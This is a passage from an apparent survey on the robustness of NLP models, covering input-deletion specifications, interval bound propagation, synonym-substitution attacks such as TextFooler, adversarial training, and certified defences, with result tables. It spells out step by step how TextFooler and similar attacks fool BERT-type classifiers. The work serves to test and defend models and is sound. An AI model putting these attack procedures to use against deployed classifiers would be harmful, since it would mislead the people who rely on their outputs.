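Longpre and colleagues also tested whether the entropy penalty makes models better at their task, by training BERT on six question-answering datasets in turn. The penalty again produced fragments that people understood better. But F1 on twelve datasets from other sources fell by 2.7 points on average, and F1 on passages with Jia and Liang's added sentences fell by 0.6. The effects varied widely, and the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1 points on those passages. Longpre and colleagues suggested that the fragments carry real information that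 people cannot recognise. In support, they showed that models trained on one dataset did much better on fragments produced by a model trained on another dataset than on random fragments.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried four fixed changes instead of a search: deleting the question, deleting function words such as "the" and "of", shuffling words, and shuffling sentences. Penalising confidence on one change often did not reduce it on another. When BERT was trained with the penalty on deleted questions, its entropy on such inputs reached the maximum of 11.9, but on inputs without function words it was 3.7, only slightly above the 3.4 of ordinary training. Penalising all four changes together made RoBERTa less confident on all four and left F1 on the normal SQuAD test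 unchanged, but F1 on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions from another source, fell from 61.8 to 25.3. The penalty on shuffled sentences alone cut it to 17.5.

### A specification instead of an entropy target

Requiring high entropy is a strong demand, and a penalty that rewards complete uncertainty is wrong when a shortened premise still supports the original label. The deletion specification of Welbl and colleagues is weaker, since it requires only that confidence in the original prediction never rises. They called this a conservative choice and noted rare exceptions, such as deleting a qualifier like "somewhat". Some researchers want predictions to change even less. *AdaptDel*, for example, is a method for certifying that a text classifier's label stays the same under a limited number of edits.

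Even the weak demand fails often. For a fifth of SNLI test examples, Welbl and colleagues could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence. In one example, the premise is "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis is "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". The model predicted entailment with 86.4% confidence on the full premise and 91.9% after they had deleted some of its words. A hinge penalty, which is zero until the specification fails and then grows with the excess, would be

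$$\max\big(0,\; P(\hat{y}\mid x') - P(\hat{y}\mid x)\big) = 0.919 - 0.864 = 0.055$$

Minimising it lowers the 91.9% probability. The ordinary task loss on the shortened premise, with the original label, would be $-\ln 0.919 = 0.084$, and minimising that would push the probability towards 100%. Training on shortened premises with their original labels would therefore make the fault worse.

For this reason, adversarial training in Welbl and colleagues' paper searches for violations of the specification and penalises them, not the task loss. They compared it with four other kinds of training, all on the Decomposable Attention Model, a fairly small network for inference. They deleted words only from premises.

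| Training | Shortened premises | What it adds to the task loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | nothing |
| Data augmentation | random deletions | the size of the violation |
| Adversarial, random | the worst of 512 random deletions | the size of the violation |
| Adversarial, beam search | the worst that a beam search finds | the size of the violation |
| Entropy regularisation | none needed | a penalty on confident predictions |
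| IBP training | a bound over all deletions | the largest violation that the bound allows |

### How interval bound propagation works

A premise of 12 words has 4,096 subsets of words, and one of 48 words has about 280 trillion. IBP covers them all in one calculation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, developed the training method for images. For every number inside the network, IBP keeps a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$. To pass an interval through it, IBP computes the midpoint $\mu$ and the radius $r$:

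$$\mu = \frac{u+l}{2},\quad r = \frac{u-l}{2},\qquad \mu' = W\mu + b,\quad r' = |W|\,r,\qquad l' = \mu'-r',\quad u'=\mu'+r'$$

$|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with its minus signs removed, because a minus sign reverses an interval without changing its width. Most networks then apply an increasing function to each number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP applies that function to both limits of each interval.

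Suppose a premise has three words with vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and the model averages them with attention weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The average $(x_1, x_2)$ is (2.6, 0.4). When words are deleted, the model rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, so $x_1$ stays between 1 and 3 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2, whichever words remain.

The next layer computes $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$ and applies ReLU. For $h_1$, the midpoint is 2 − 1 = 1 and the radius is 1 + 1 = 2, so the interval runs from −1 to 3. After ReLU, it runs from 0 to 3. The entailment score is $s = h_1 - 0.5h_2$, and the probability of entailment is $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

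| Quantity | Full premise | IBP lower limit | IBP upper limit | Highest value after any real deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $h_1$ after ReLU | 2.2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $h_2$ after ReLU | 3.0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| $s$ | 0.7 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of entailment | 66.8% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 81.8% |

The specification fails in this example because confidence rises to 81.8% when only the third word remains. IBP overstates the rise because it treats the intervals as independent. It allows $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be 3 and 2 at once, although no average of these three vectors has both values. It then combines the highest $h_1$ with the lowest $h_2$. Each further layer can add such errors, so bounds loosen with depth. An upper limit of 66.8% or less would have proved that no deletion raises the model's confidence.

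The real model also adds up one vector for each premise word. All the entries are positive, so every deletion lowers the sum. If three words contribute 1, 2 and 4 to an entry, the full sum is 7, and deleting at least one word while keeping at least one leaves a sum between 1 and 6. Welbl and colleagues used such limits for the sums and the averages, then applied ordinary IBP to the layers that follow. With three labels, the upper limit on the probability of entailment comes from the highest possible score for entailment and the lowest for the other two. Certified training against synonyms combines the lowest score for the correct label with the highest scores for the others, because the danger there is that the correct label loses probability.

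To turn the bound into a penalty, they applied the hinge to the upper limit $\overline{P}$ for the correct label $y$:

$$R = \max\big(0,\; \overline{P}(y) - P(y\mid x)\big)$$

In the small example this is 0.924 − 0.668 = 0.256, although the worst real rise is only 0.15. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network and needs no search. Gowal and colleagues found that training is unstable if it starts with the full intervals, so they began with intervals of zero width and slowly widened them. The network then adapts so that its bounds become tighter. On handwritten digits, 8.1% of test images lacked a proof of correct classification, down from an earlier best of 19.3%. Welbl and colleagues also widened the intervals gradually and raised the number of deleted words from one to 48.

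### Five kinds of training compared

They measured each model's clean accuracy, verified accuracy, and accuracy under a beam-search attack that looked for violations. The true share of examples that are both correct and free of violations lies between the verified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

| Training, in % | SNLI clean | SNLI verified | SNLI beam search | MNLI clean | MNLI verified | MNLI beam search |
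|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 60.00 | 7.77 | 8.77 |
| Data augmentation | 76.37 | 5.09 | 6.27 | 62.02 | 1.93 | 4.26 |
| Adversarial, random | 76.89 | 1.79 | 4.16 | 61.89 | 2.60 | 5.04 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 76.09 | 5.48 | 23.76 | 58.74 | 0.45 | 7.44 |
| Entropy regularisation | 77.32 | 5.82 | 6.28 | 60.74 | 8.83 | 9.47 |
| IBP training | 75.51 | 18.36 | 19.26 | 44.95 | 17.44 | 19.07 |

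With standard training, the model was right on 77% of SNLI examples, but it was both right and satisfied the specification on at most 3.36%. Entropy regularisation roughly doubled this verified share without reducing clean accuracy, but the share remained tiny. IBP training raised it to 18.36% but reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

On MNLI, IBP training lowered clean accuracy by 15 points but gave by far the highest verified accuracy. The three methods that penalise violations on individual shortened premises did worse than standard training. Beam search can only overestimate their verified accuracy, yet its figures for all three are below the 7.77% proved with IBP for standard training. Welbl and colleagues pointed to the length of the premises. MNLI premises are 6.2 words longer on average, and six extra words multiply the number of possible deletions by 64, so a random sample or a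 narrow search covers much less of the space.

The SNLI figures do not show whether beam-search adversarial training or IBP training is better. The beam-search model's true score could be anywhere from 5.48% to 23.76%, and its test used the same kind of search as its training. Welbl and colleagues therefore checked every possible deletion for SNLI inputs of up to 12 words.

| Training, short SNLI inputs, in % | Beam search | Exhaustive check | Verified by IBP |
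|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.37 | 5.13 | 4.34 |
| Data augmentation | 8.78 | 8.59 | 6.48 |
| Adversarial, random | 7.03 | 6.88 | 1.87 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 32.14 | 31.90 | 5.13 |
| Entropy regularisation | 9.28 | 8.90 | 8.35 |
| IBP training | 20.94 | 20.68 | 19.29 |

On these inputs, adversarial training did clearly better than IBP training, with 31.90% against 20.68%. The exhaustive check found almost no violations that the beam search had missed, so the model had not merely learned to evade the search. But IBP could verify only 5.13% of the adversarially trained model's examples, because adversarial training does nothing to keep the bounds tight. IBP training is therefore better when the measure is the number of guarantees.

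The comparison may understate the benefit of adversarial training, because Welbl and colleagues chose every model's settings and stopping point by its verified accuracy. For longer premises, nobody knows which model violates the specification less often. Evaluating 300 SNLI examples took 3 seconds with IBP, 505 seconds with beam search and nearly 13 hours with exhaustive search, even though the exhaustive search stopped after 200,000 model runs per example.

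A model can also satisfy the specification perfectly by ignoring the premise, since deleting premise words then never changes its confidence. Such a model can still be right quite often, because the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues in them, such as the "not" or "never" that contradictions often contain. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 54.3% of MNLI examples correctly. Its verified accuracy under premise deletion would also be 54.3%, three times that of IBP training, and its clean accuracy would be higher too. Yet ignoring the premise is an extreme form of the fault that the specification is meant to catch. IBP training may have made the model rely less on the premise, since a premise with less influence produces narrower bounds. The specification therefore needs a second requirement,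 for example that confidence must fall when the deleted words matter. Welbl and colleagues mention steadily decreasing certainty as an alternative.

### The same fault in well-calibrated models

Feng and colleagues attributed models' tendency to keep their predictions on meaningless fragments to overconfidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If overconfidence were the only cause, a well-calibrated model should not show this tendency.

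Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, tested this with RoBERTa on fact verification, where a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. They trained some models with general penalties on overconfidence. The best penalties narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy but did not make the shortened claims any longer. On COVIDFact, a dataset of claims about COVID-19, the gap fell from 15.2 points to 6.6, but claims still shrank to 5.2 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 5.8 under standard training. On VitaminC, which is based on Wikipedia, the gap fell from 4.0 points to 1.7, and claims shrank to 2.3 tokens instead of 2.4.

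Applying the entropy penalty to reduced claims, as Feng and colleagues had done, lengthened the fragments to 6.2 tokens on COVIDFact and 4.2 on VitaminC. The calibration gaps were 13.5 and 4.1 points, about the same as with standard training but larger than when the penalty was applied to ordinary claims (7.3 and 2.6).

Longer fragments were not always more meaningful. In COVIDFact, a false claim differs from a true one by a single key word, such as "higher" in place of "lower". With standard training, 49.5% of correctly classified fragments still contained that word. The entropy penalty on reduced claims raised this to 60.1%, but a related penalty that produced the longest fragments, at 7.2 tokens, lowered it to 36.5%. Feng and colleagues had used length as a sign of improvement, but on this evidence it is unreliable.

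Kruengkrai and Yamagishi then trained new models only on reduced claims with their correct labels. On FEVER, another fact-verification dataset, such a model classified 94.1% of reduced test claims correctly, compared with 79.4% for a model trained and tested on random fragments of the same lengths. They concluded that reduced claims contain valid statistical patterns. The test is somewhat circular, because the words kept in each claim were those that preserved an earlier model's prediction, which was usually correct. Still, the result agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding that fragments transfer between datasets, and it may explain why penalising confidence on fragments can reduce accuracy elsewhere.

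### Larger models with missing information

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the deletion experiments on eight large language models. They removed whole classes of words, such as all nouns, and measured how much of its accuracy above chance each model kept. On MNLI without nouns, the seven models that answered without reasoning kept 36–70%, and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the task, kept 72%. Size made little difference on MNLI, where versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters kept 68% and 70%. On ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models, the seven models and RoBERTa kept only 14–29%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, was the exception, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but they tested it on only 400 examples of each.

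Deleting words also made many models favour a single label. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI examples, up from 52% on the full text.

To rule out memorisation of MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new examples based on recent Wikipedia text. Some had hypotheses in the style of MNLI, and others avoided its known clues. When nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style examples. When only nouns and verbs remained, without words like "not", the seven models tested this way did better on the examples without clues. With the complete text, the models labelled 93–98% of the examples without clues correctly, so they could also do the task without relying on those clues. Their apparent undersensitivity on MNLI thus comes largely from clues in the dataset, and a penalty that lowers confidence on fragments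 does not remove those clues from the full examples.

These experiments measured accuracy, not confidence. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, came closer to the deletion specification by asking GPT-4o mini SQuAD questions with progressively less of the passage. He asked each question ten times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. On 148 questions for which the model needed the passage, removing it entirely reduced accuracy to 5%, while confidence fell from almost 100% to 52%. On average, the model would have met the requirement that confidence not rise, but it was still badly overconfident. Without the passage, it gave the same wrong answer almost every time to about 10% of the questions in a wider sample of 400. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for in a passage about American football, it answered "Asian Football Confederation".

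Giving models the option to abstain does not solve the problem either. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models clinical questions that lacked essential information and included "insufficient information" as a possible answer. Even the better models chose that option in fewer than 40% of cases, and open-weight models chose it much less often.

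## Text classifiers attacked with synonyms

Replacing a word with a synonym should not change how a classifier labels a text, but it often does. This is oversensitivity, the opposite of the fault that word deletion exposes. Researchers have tried to reduce it with both adversarial training and penalties, often on the same data. Much of the work uses IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews that average more than 200 words.

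### How TextFooler chooses its words

If a text has $N$ words and each has $M$ possible substitutes, an attacker can write $(M+1)^N-1$ altered versions, because each word can also stay as it is. Ten words with five substitutes each give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. No practical attack tries them all. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that works through the text one word at a time. It needs the model's confidence scores but not its parameters.

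1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion flips the prediction, it adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It then ranks the words by this score and removes common function words such as "the" and "when" from the list.
2. It takes the most important word and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms. It drops any whose similarity to the word is below 0.7.
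3. It discards substitutes that are a different part of speech. It also discards those that change the sentence too much, which it judges by comparing vectors that a separate network computes for the two sentences.
4. It runs the model with each remaining substitute. If any of them changes the prediction, it chooses the one whose sentence is closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

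The deletion score is nearly the same as the one Feng and colleagues used for input reduction, but they deleted the least important words, while TextFooler replaces the most important ones. For the ten-word text, TextFooler needs at most ten runs for the ranking and 50 for the substitutes. The search saves runs by never revisiting a word, so it can miss combinations that would have fooled the model.

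TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. On average, it changed 6.1% of the words and ran the model 1,134 times per review. The same attack cut the accuracy of a convolutional network (CNN), an older design that processes text in short overlapping stretches, from 89.2% to zero.

Other attacks differ mainly in where they find substitutes and how they search. PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, and BAE uses BERT to fill in a hidden word. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. PSO also improves many candidates at once, and takes its substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks words into units of meaning.

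### Adversarial training with real words

Running TextFooler on every example at every training step would be far too slow. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) made the attack cheaper and ran it less often. Their method, A2T, works as follows:

1. Train the model normally for one pass through the data.
2. Shuffle the data and attack the current model on one example after another. Keep each altered text that fools the model, with its original label, and skip the examples on which the attack fails. Stop when the altered texts number 20% of the training set.
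3. Train on the original and altered texts together, giving both losses equal weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more, with new attacks each time.

A2T ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding. One forward and one backward pass rank every word in the text, whereas TextFooler needs a pass for each word. A2T also uses a smaller network to check sentence similarity. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. Raising the share of altered texts above 20% did not make the model more robust.

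### Adversarial training on shifted embeddings

The alternative is to shift the embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did, and let the gradient choose the direction. With projected gradient descent (PGD), training on a batch of texts goes like this:

1. Start from a small random shift $\delta$ of the embeddings.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $\delta$, and move a distance $\alpha$ in that direction: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\, g/\lVert g\rVert$.
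3. If $\delta$ is now longer than the allowed radius $\varepsilon$, shrink it to that length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then update the model to lower its loss on the shifted embeddings.

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, the shift starts at zero and the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient has length 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a step of 0.1 gives the shift (0.06, 0.08). The loss rises by roughly 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. A shift of the same length at right angles, (0.08, −0.06), would leave the loss almost unchanged. If the gradient at the new point is (4, 3), a second step brings the shift to (0.14, 0.14). With a radius of 0.1, PGD then shrinks the shift to about (0.07, 0.07).

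PGD uses only the final shift to update the model. *FreeLB* (2019) describes a variant that also uses the intermediate shifts, so the model trains on more varied examples without extra computation. Its purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, not security.

### Shifts that match no word

The point (0.06, 0.08) may not be near any word, so training on it may do little against an attacker who has to type real words. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, compared the shapes that different methods use to enclose a word and its synonyms. If "film" is at (0, 0), "movie" at (1, 0) and "picture" at (0, 1), a circle centred on "film" that reaches both synonyms has an area of 3.14, most of it far from either synonym. The smallest box, which IBP uses, has an area of 1 but includes the empty corner at (1, 1). The convex hull,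 which is the smallest convex shape containing all three words, is a triangle with an area of 0.5.

Their method, ASCC, searches only inside the hull. Every point there is a weighted average of the words, so the search adjusts the weights and never has to project a point back into the hull. However, a point inside the hull can be a mixture rather than a real word. For example, the shift (0.06, 0.08) lies inside the triangle and equals 86% "film", 6% "movie" and 8% "picture". ASCC therefore subtracts the entropy of the weights from what the search maximises. The entropy is 0 for a single word, 0.50 for this mixture and 1.10 for an equal mixture, so subtracting it favours real words. This term regularises the attack and doesn't directly affect the model's parameters. The model learns from the task loss on the original text and a penalty on any change in its output under attack.

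Dong and colleagues tested an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, on IMDB. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 20.1% after training on shifts inside a circle and 79.0% after training with ASCC. For a CNN, the figures were 36.7% and 78.2%. In one test, removing the entropy term lowered accuracy under PWWS from 75.7% to 61.6% and clean accuracy from 82.2% to 80.6%. ASCC also trains the word vectors, and putting those vectors into a normally trained LSTM raised its accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 73.4%.

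### What adversarial training changes

Yoo and Qi measured how often attacks succeed, so lower figures are better. They used A2T's own attack and four that the model had not trained on: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO. Besides IMDB, they tested on Yelp reviews, the shorter film reviews of the MR dataset, and SNLI.

| BERT, attack success in % | A2T's attack, standard training | A2T's attack, after A2T | Mean of four held-out attacks, standard training | Mean of four held-out attacks, after A2T |
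|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9 | 12.7 | 69.2 | 50.0 |
| Yelp | 25.4 | 11.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 |
| MR | 20.9 | 13.2 | 77.0 | 73.9 |
| SNLI | 53.3 | 15.6 | 91.2 | 88.7 |

Adversarial training helped against held-out attacks in nearly every comparison, but very little outside IMDB. On SNLI, it cut the success rate of A2T's own attack by more than two thirds, while the held-out attacks still succeeded almost nine times out of ten. A2T's attack has stricter limits on which substitutes it can use, and the protection seems to weaken against attacks that go outside those limits.

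After A2T training, BERT correctly classified 94% of the altered IMDB reviews that TextFooler had used to fool the normally trained model. But when TextFooler generated new attacks against the A2T-trained model, it still succeeded 66% of the time, a vulnerability that testing only on the old attacks would have hidden.

A2T had a small effect on ordinary accuracy. BERT's clean accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and from 92.13% to 92.50% on Yelp. Across two models and four datasets, A2T improved clean accuracy and cross-domain accuracy in six of eight cases each, always by less than a point. The largest loss was 2.2 points, for a model trained on MR and tested on Yelp. A variant that let BERT propose the substitutes usually lowered both kinds of accuracy. Yoo and Qi attribute this to BERT suggesting words that fit the context but may change the meaning. For example, BERT could replace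 "wonderful" with "awful", and the altered review would then carry the wrong label.

Yoo and Qi also tested interpretability with LIME, a method that estimates which words mattered most to a prediction. If its estimates are accurate, deleting those words should lower the model's confidence. Yoo and Qi deleted up to ten of them and averaged the drop in confidence. A2T raised BERT's score on IMDB from 7.78 to 10.74, with smaller gains on the other review datasets. RoBERTa's scores stayed near zero. On Yelp its score was −1.09 before A2T and −1.01 after, so deleting the words LIME ranked highest made it slightly more confident, much like the inference models that Welbl and colleagues studied.

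Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, repeated part of this work and disagreed with much of it. They also tried back-translation, a form of data augmentation that rewords a text by translating it into another language and back.

| Training of BERT on IMDB | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy on Yelp, % | TextFooler success, % | Mean success of four attacks, % | Training time, minutes |
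|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.49 | 91.24 | 80.6 | 63.8 | 79 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 91.50 | 45.9 | 41.6 | 211 |
| A2T | 92.59 | 89.97 | 86.5 | 59.5 | 1,601 |
| PGD, task loss | 93.80 | 92.11 | 94.7 | 66.2 | 158 |
| PGD, penalty on change of output | 93.24 | 92.09 | 91.5 | 71.4 | 163 |

Here A2T lowered clean and cross-domain accuracy and made the model easier for TextFooler to fool. A2T's own attack still succeeded 51.1% of the time, whereas Yoo and Qi measured 12.7%. The same attack fooled the undefended model 59.5% of the time here and 42.9% in Yoo and Qi's paper, so the two papers' attacks or base models differed. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times, which makes their averages somewhat more reliable. But the claim that A2T improves accuracy by half a point is weak, because a second group found a loss of nearly a point.

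The last two rows are a rare direct comparison of adversarial training with a penalty. Both methods use gradient search to find embedding shifts. One trains on the task loss at the shifted point, and the other penalises the difference between the model's outputs on the original and shifted text. Training on the task loss gave better clean accuracy and lower average attack success on both IMDB and MR. The penalty can make a model worse. In a linear model with one weight $\theta$, for example, a shift $\delta$ changes the output by $\theta\delta$, so penalising $(\theta\delta)^2$ just shrinks the weight, whatever the labels are.

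On IMDB, though, both methods were worse than standard training on average. Back-translation, which uses no search, gave the best protection, just as random name swaps had beaten a search in reading comprehension. On the shorter MR reviews, average attack success was about the same for back-translation (56.5%) and A2T (56.1%), compared with 62.0% for standard training.

### The 2021 comparison of defences

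PGD may have done poorly because its shifts were too small, as Altinisik and colleagues limited them to a length of 0.003. A year earlier, *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had found that the size of the shift matters a great deal. It compared ten existing defences and a new one on BERT, using IMDB and AG News, a dataset of news items in four categories. The attacks were limited to 50 substitutes per word and could change at most 10% of the words in a film review or 30% in a news item. Defences that needed a synonym list had to use a different one from the attacker's.

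| Defence, in % | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 93.2 | 26.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 91.5 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 92.3 | 22.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

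FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' version of FreeLB, removes the limit on the shift and takes more steps. With PGD, raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 43.6%, and raising it to 1 added only 1.6 points. FreeLB++'s clean accuracy peaked at five steps and its accuracy under attack peaked at 30, and each declined with further steps. Li and colleagues suggested that this was because distant points no longer resemble the original text.

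ASCC's 19.4% on IMDB is far below the 79.0% that Dong and colleagues reported. The models and attacks differ, but the synonym list also affects accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave ASCC the attacker's list, which a real attacker would not share, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0%. SAFER, a randomised method, gained 14.8 points when given the same list.

### What it left unfixed in Arabic

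Synonyms are only one way to alter a text. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, attacked five BERT-type models that classify the sentiment of tweets. One attack inserts diacritics, the vowel marks that everyday Arabic mostly omits. A visual attack swaps letters that differ only by a dot, and a third paraphrases the whole tweet. They then trained the models adversarially and tested them again.

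| Accuracy under attack, in % | Diacritics, before | Diacritics, after | Visual, before | Visual, after | Paraphrase, before | Paraphrase, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 2 | 22.6 | 0 | 20.9 | 14 | 52.3 |
| CaMeLBERT | 15 | 30.4 | 17 | 33.9 | 22 | 67.3 |
| mBERT | 45 | 55.7 | 48 | 57.4 | 28 | 60.6 |
| XLM-T | 65 | 73.0 | 73 | 79.1 | 11 | 48.4 |
| MARBERT | 94 | 95.7 | 86 | 89.6 | 14 | 62.4 |

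Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered text by about 1–2% and increased training time by 25–40%. It helped most against paraphrases, but these were the easiest to prepare for because the same set was used against all five models. Diacritics and visual swaps remained effective against most models. AraBERT, which had correctly classified 94% of unaltered tweets, still misclassified more than three-quarters of the tweets with added diacritics.

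MARBERT was the exception, and it had resisted both attacks before any adversarial training. Alajmi and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining on tweets in many dialects and mixed scripts. MARBERT's advantage over AraBERT is far larger than any gain from adversarial training against these two attacks. Deleting all diacritics from every input would completely undo the diacritics attack without any training, because the original tweets contained none.

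### Training on a worst-case bound

Adversarial training improves a model only on the cases that its search finds. Jia and colleagues instead minimised a limit on the loss over every allowed combination of substitutes:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\,\overline{L}(\theta,x,y)$$

Here $L$ is the task loss on the original text, $\overline{L}$ is the upper limit that IBP computes, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight that limit gets. Training with this objective kept accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB at 75%, compared with 35% for data augmentation and 8% for normal training. Augmentation remained well below IBP training even with up to 64 random variants of each review.

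Augmentation did much better on SNLI, where the attacker could change only the hypothesis, usually a short sentence. Under attack, the simplest model had 40.5% accuracy with normal training, 68.5% with augmentation and 75.0% with the bound. Random samples cover a much larger share of the combinations when there are few words to change.

A simpler way to guarantee robustness would be to treat all synonyms as the same word. Jia and colleagues found that merging every word with its neighbours, then with its neighbours' neighbours, and so on, would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group. That group would include "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The bound avoids this because it covers only the neighbours of the words in the text.

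Training on the bound also changed which attacks succeeded. When an attack fooled the normally trained CNN, the model's confidence in its original answer had been over 70% in 92% of cases, compared with 14% of cases for the model trained on the bound. Against the latter, the genetic attack almost always either succeeded after a couple of substitutions or failed.

Clean accuracy on IMDB fell by eight points. The CNN scored only 86% on its own training data, and making it wider or deeper did not help, so the loose bound seems to limit its accuracy. The word vectors also had to change during training. With fixed vectors, no CNN exceeded 52.2% verified accuracy, because the boxes around the synonyms were too large. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as normal, but checking 1,000 reviews afterwards took five seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic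 attack.

Jia and colleagues proved robustness only for small networks and for at most eight neighbours per word. TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours from a similar set of vectors, and the proof does not cover the rest. LSTMs had lower verified accuracy than CNNs (63.0% against 74.2%) because the intervals widen at every word an LSTM reads. The intervals are too wide to be useful for BERT.

### Randomised certificates

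For large models, researchers have turned to certificates based on voting. These methods classify many random variants of a text and return the most common answer. SAFER creates the variants by replacing words with random synonyms, and RanMASK does so by hiding random words. Neither requires access to the network's internals.

Suppose RanMASK hides 90 of the 100 words in a review, differently each time, and the model calls 75% of the variants positive. An attacker who changes one word can affect only the 10% of variants in which that word is visible. At least 65% will still be positive, so the majority answer cannot change. Two changed words can affect about 19% of the variants, which leaves at least 56% positive. Three can affect about 27%, which could leave only 48%, so the guarantee covers at most two changed words. It holds for any replacement words, so no synonym list is needed. But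 the 75% is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

Counting votes can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues found that SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% when it averaged the model's scores and 78.6% when it counted votes. They attribute the difference to the attack getting less feedback from vote counts. When nearly all variants vote the same way, replacing one word barely changes the count, so TextFooler can't identify which substitutes bring it closer to success.

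*CluCERT* (2025) applies this kind of certificate to GPT-3.5, which was by then several generations old. The method doesn't need access to the model's parameters, but certifying a single answer still takes a lot of computation because it uses 1,000 altered versions of each input. The tests cover 2,000 inputs per dataset. *AdaptDel* deletes random words instead, so its certificates also cover attacks that insert or delete words. It adjusts the share of deleted words to properties of the input, such as length. In its best case, the median number of altered texts that a certificate covers was 10<sup>30</sup> times larger than with earlier methods.

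### Penalties on sensitivity

A newer line of work penalises how strongly a network can react to any small change in its input. It needs neither a search nor a synonym list. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a number $M_{ij}$ that the slope of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ can never exceed. If a substitution shifts the input by $\delta$, then

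$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

For the earlier shift of (0.06, 0.08) and limits of 2 and 1, the output can change by at most 2 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.08 = 0.20. Training adds the sum of all the $M_{ij}$ to the task loss. On IMDB, a CNN trained this way had 90.2% accuracy on clean text and 76.3% under the PWWS attack, compared with 81.7% and 75.9% for IBP training. A BERT-based model had 90.6% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, compared with 10.3% for standard BERT. For an LSTM, one pass through the data took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes with IBP.

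If these results hold up, they avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy that certified training causes. However, Bouri and Saoud report accuracy under attack, which can only overestimate robustness, and call it "certified robust accuracy". They give no verified accuracy to compare with the 74.2% of Jia and colleagues. They also argue that low sensitivity makes it hard for a search to find effective substitutions. That would be true of a robust model, but also of one that only obscures the signal used to guide the search.

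Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a second penalty, on how quickly the slope itself can change. Their new bound is the old one plus a term of

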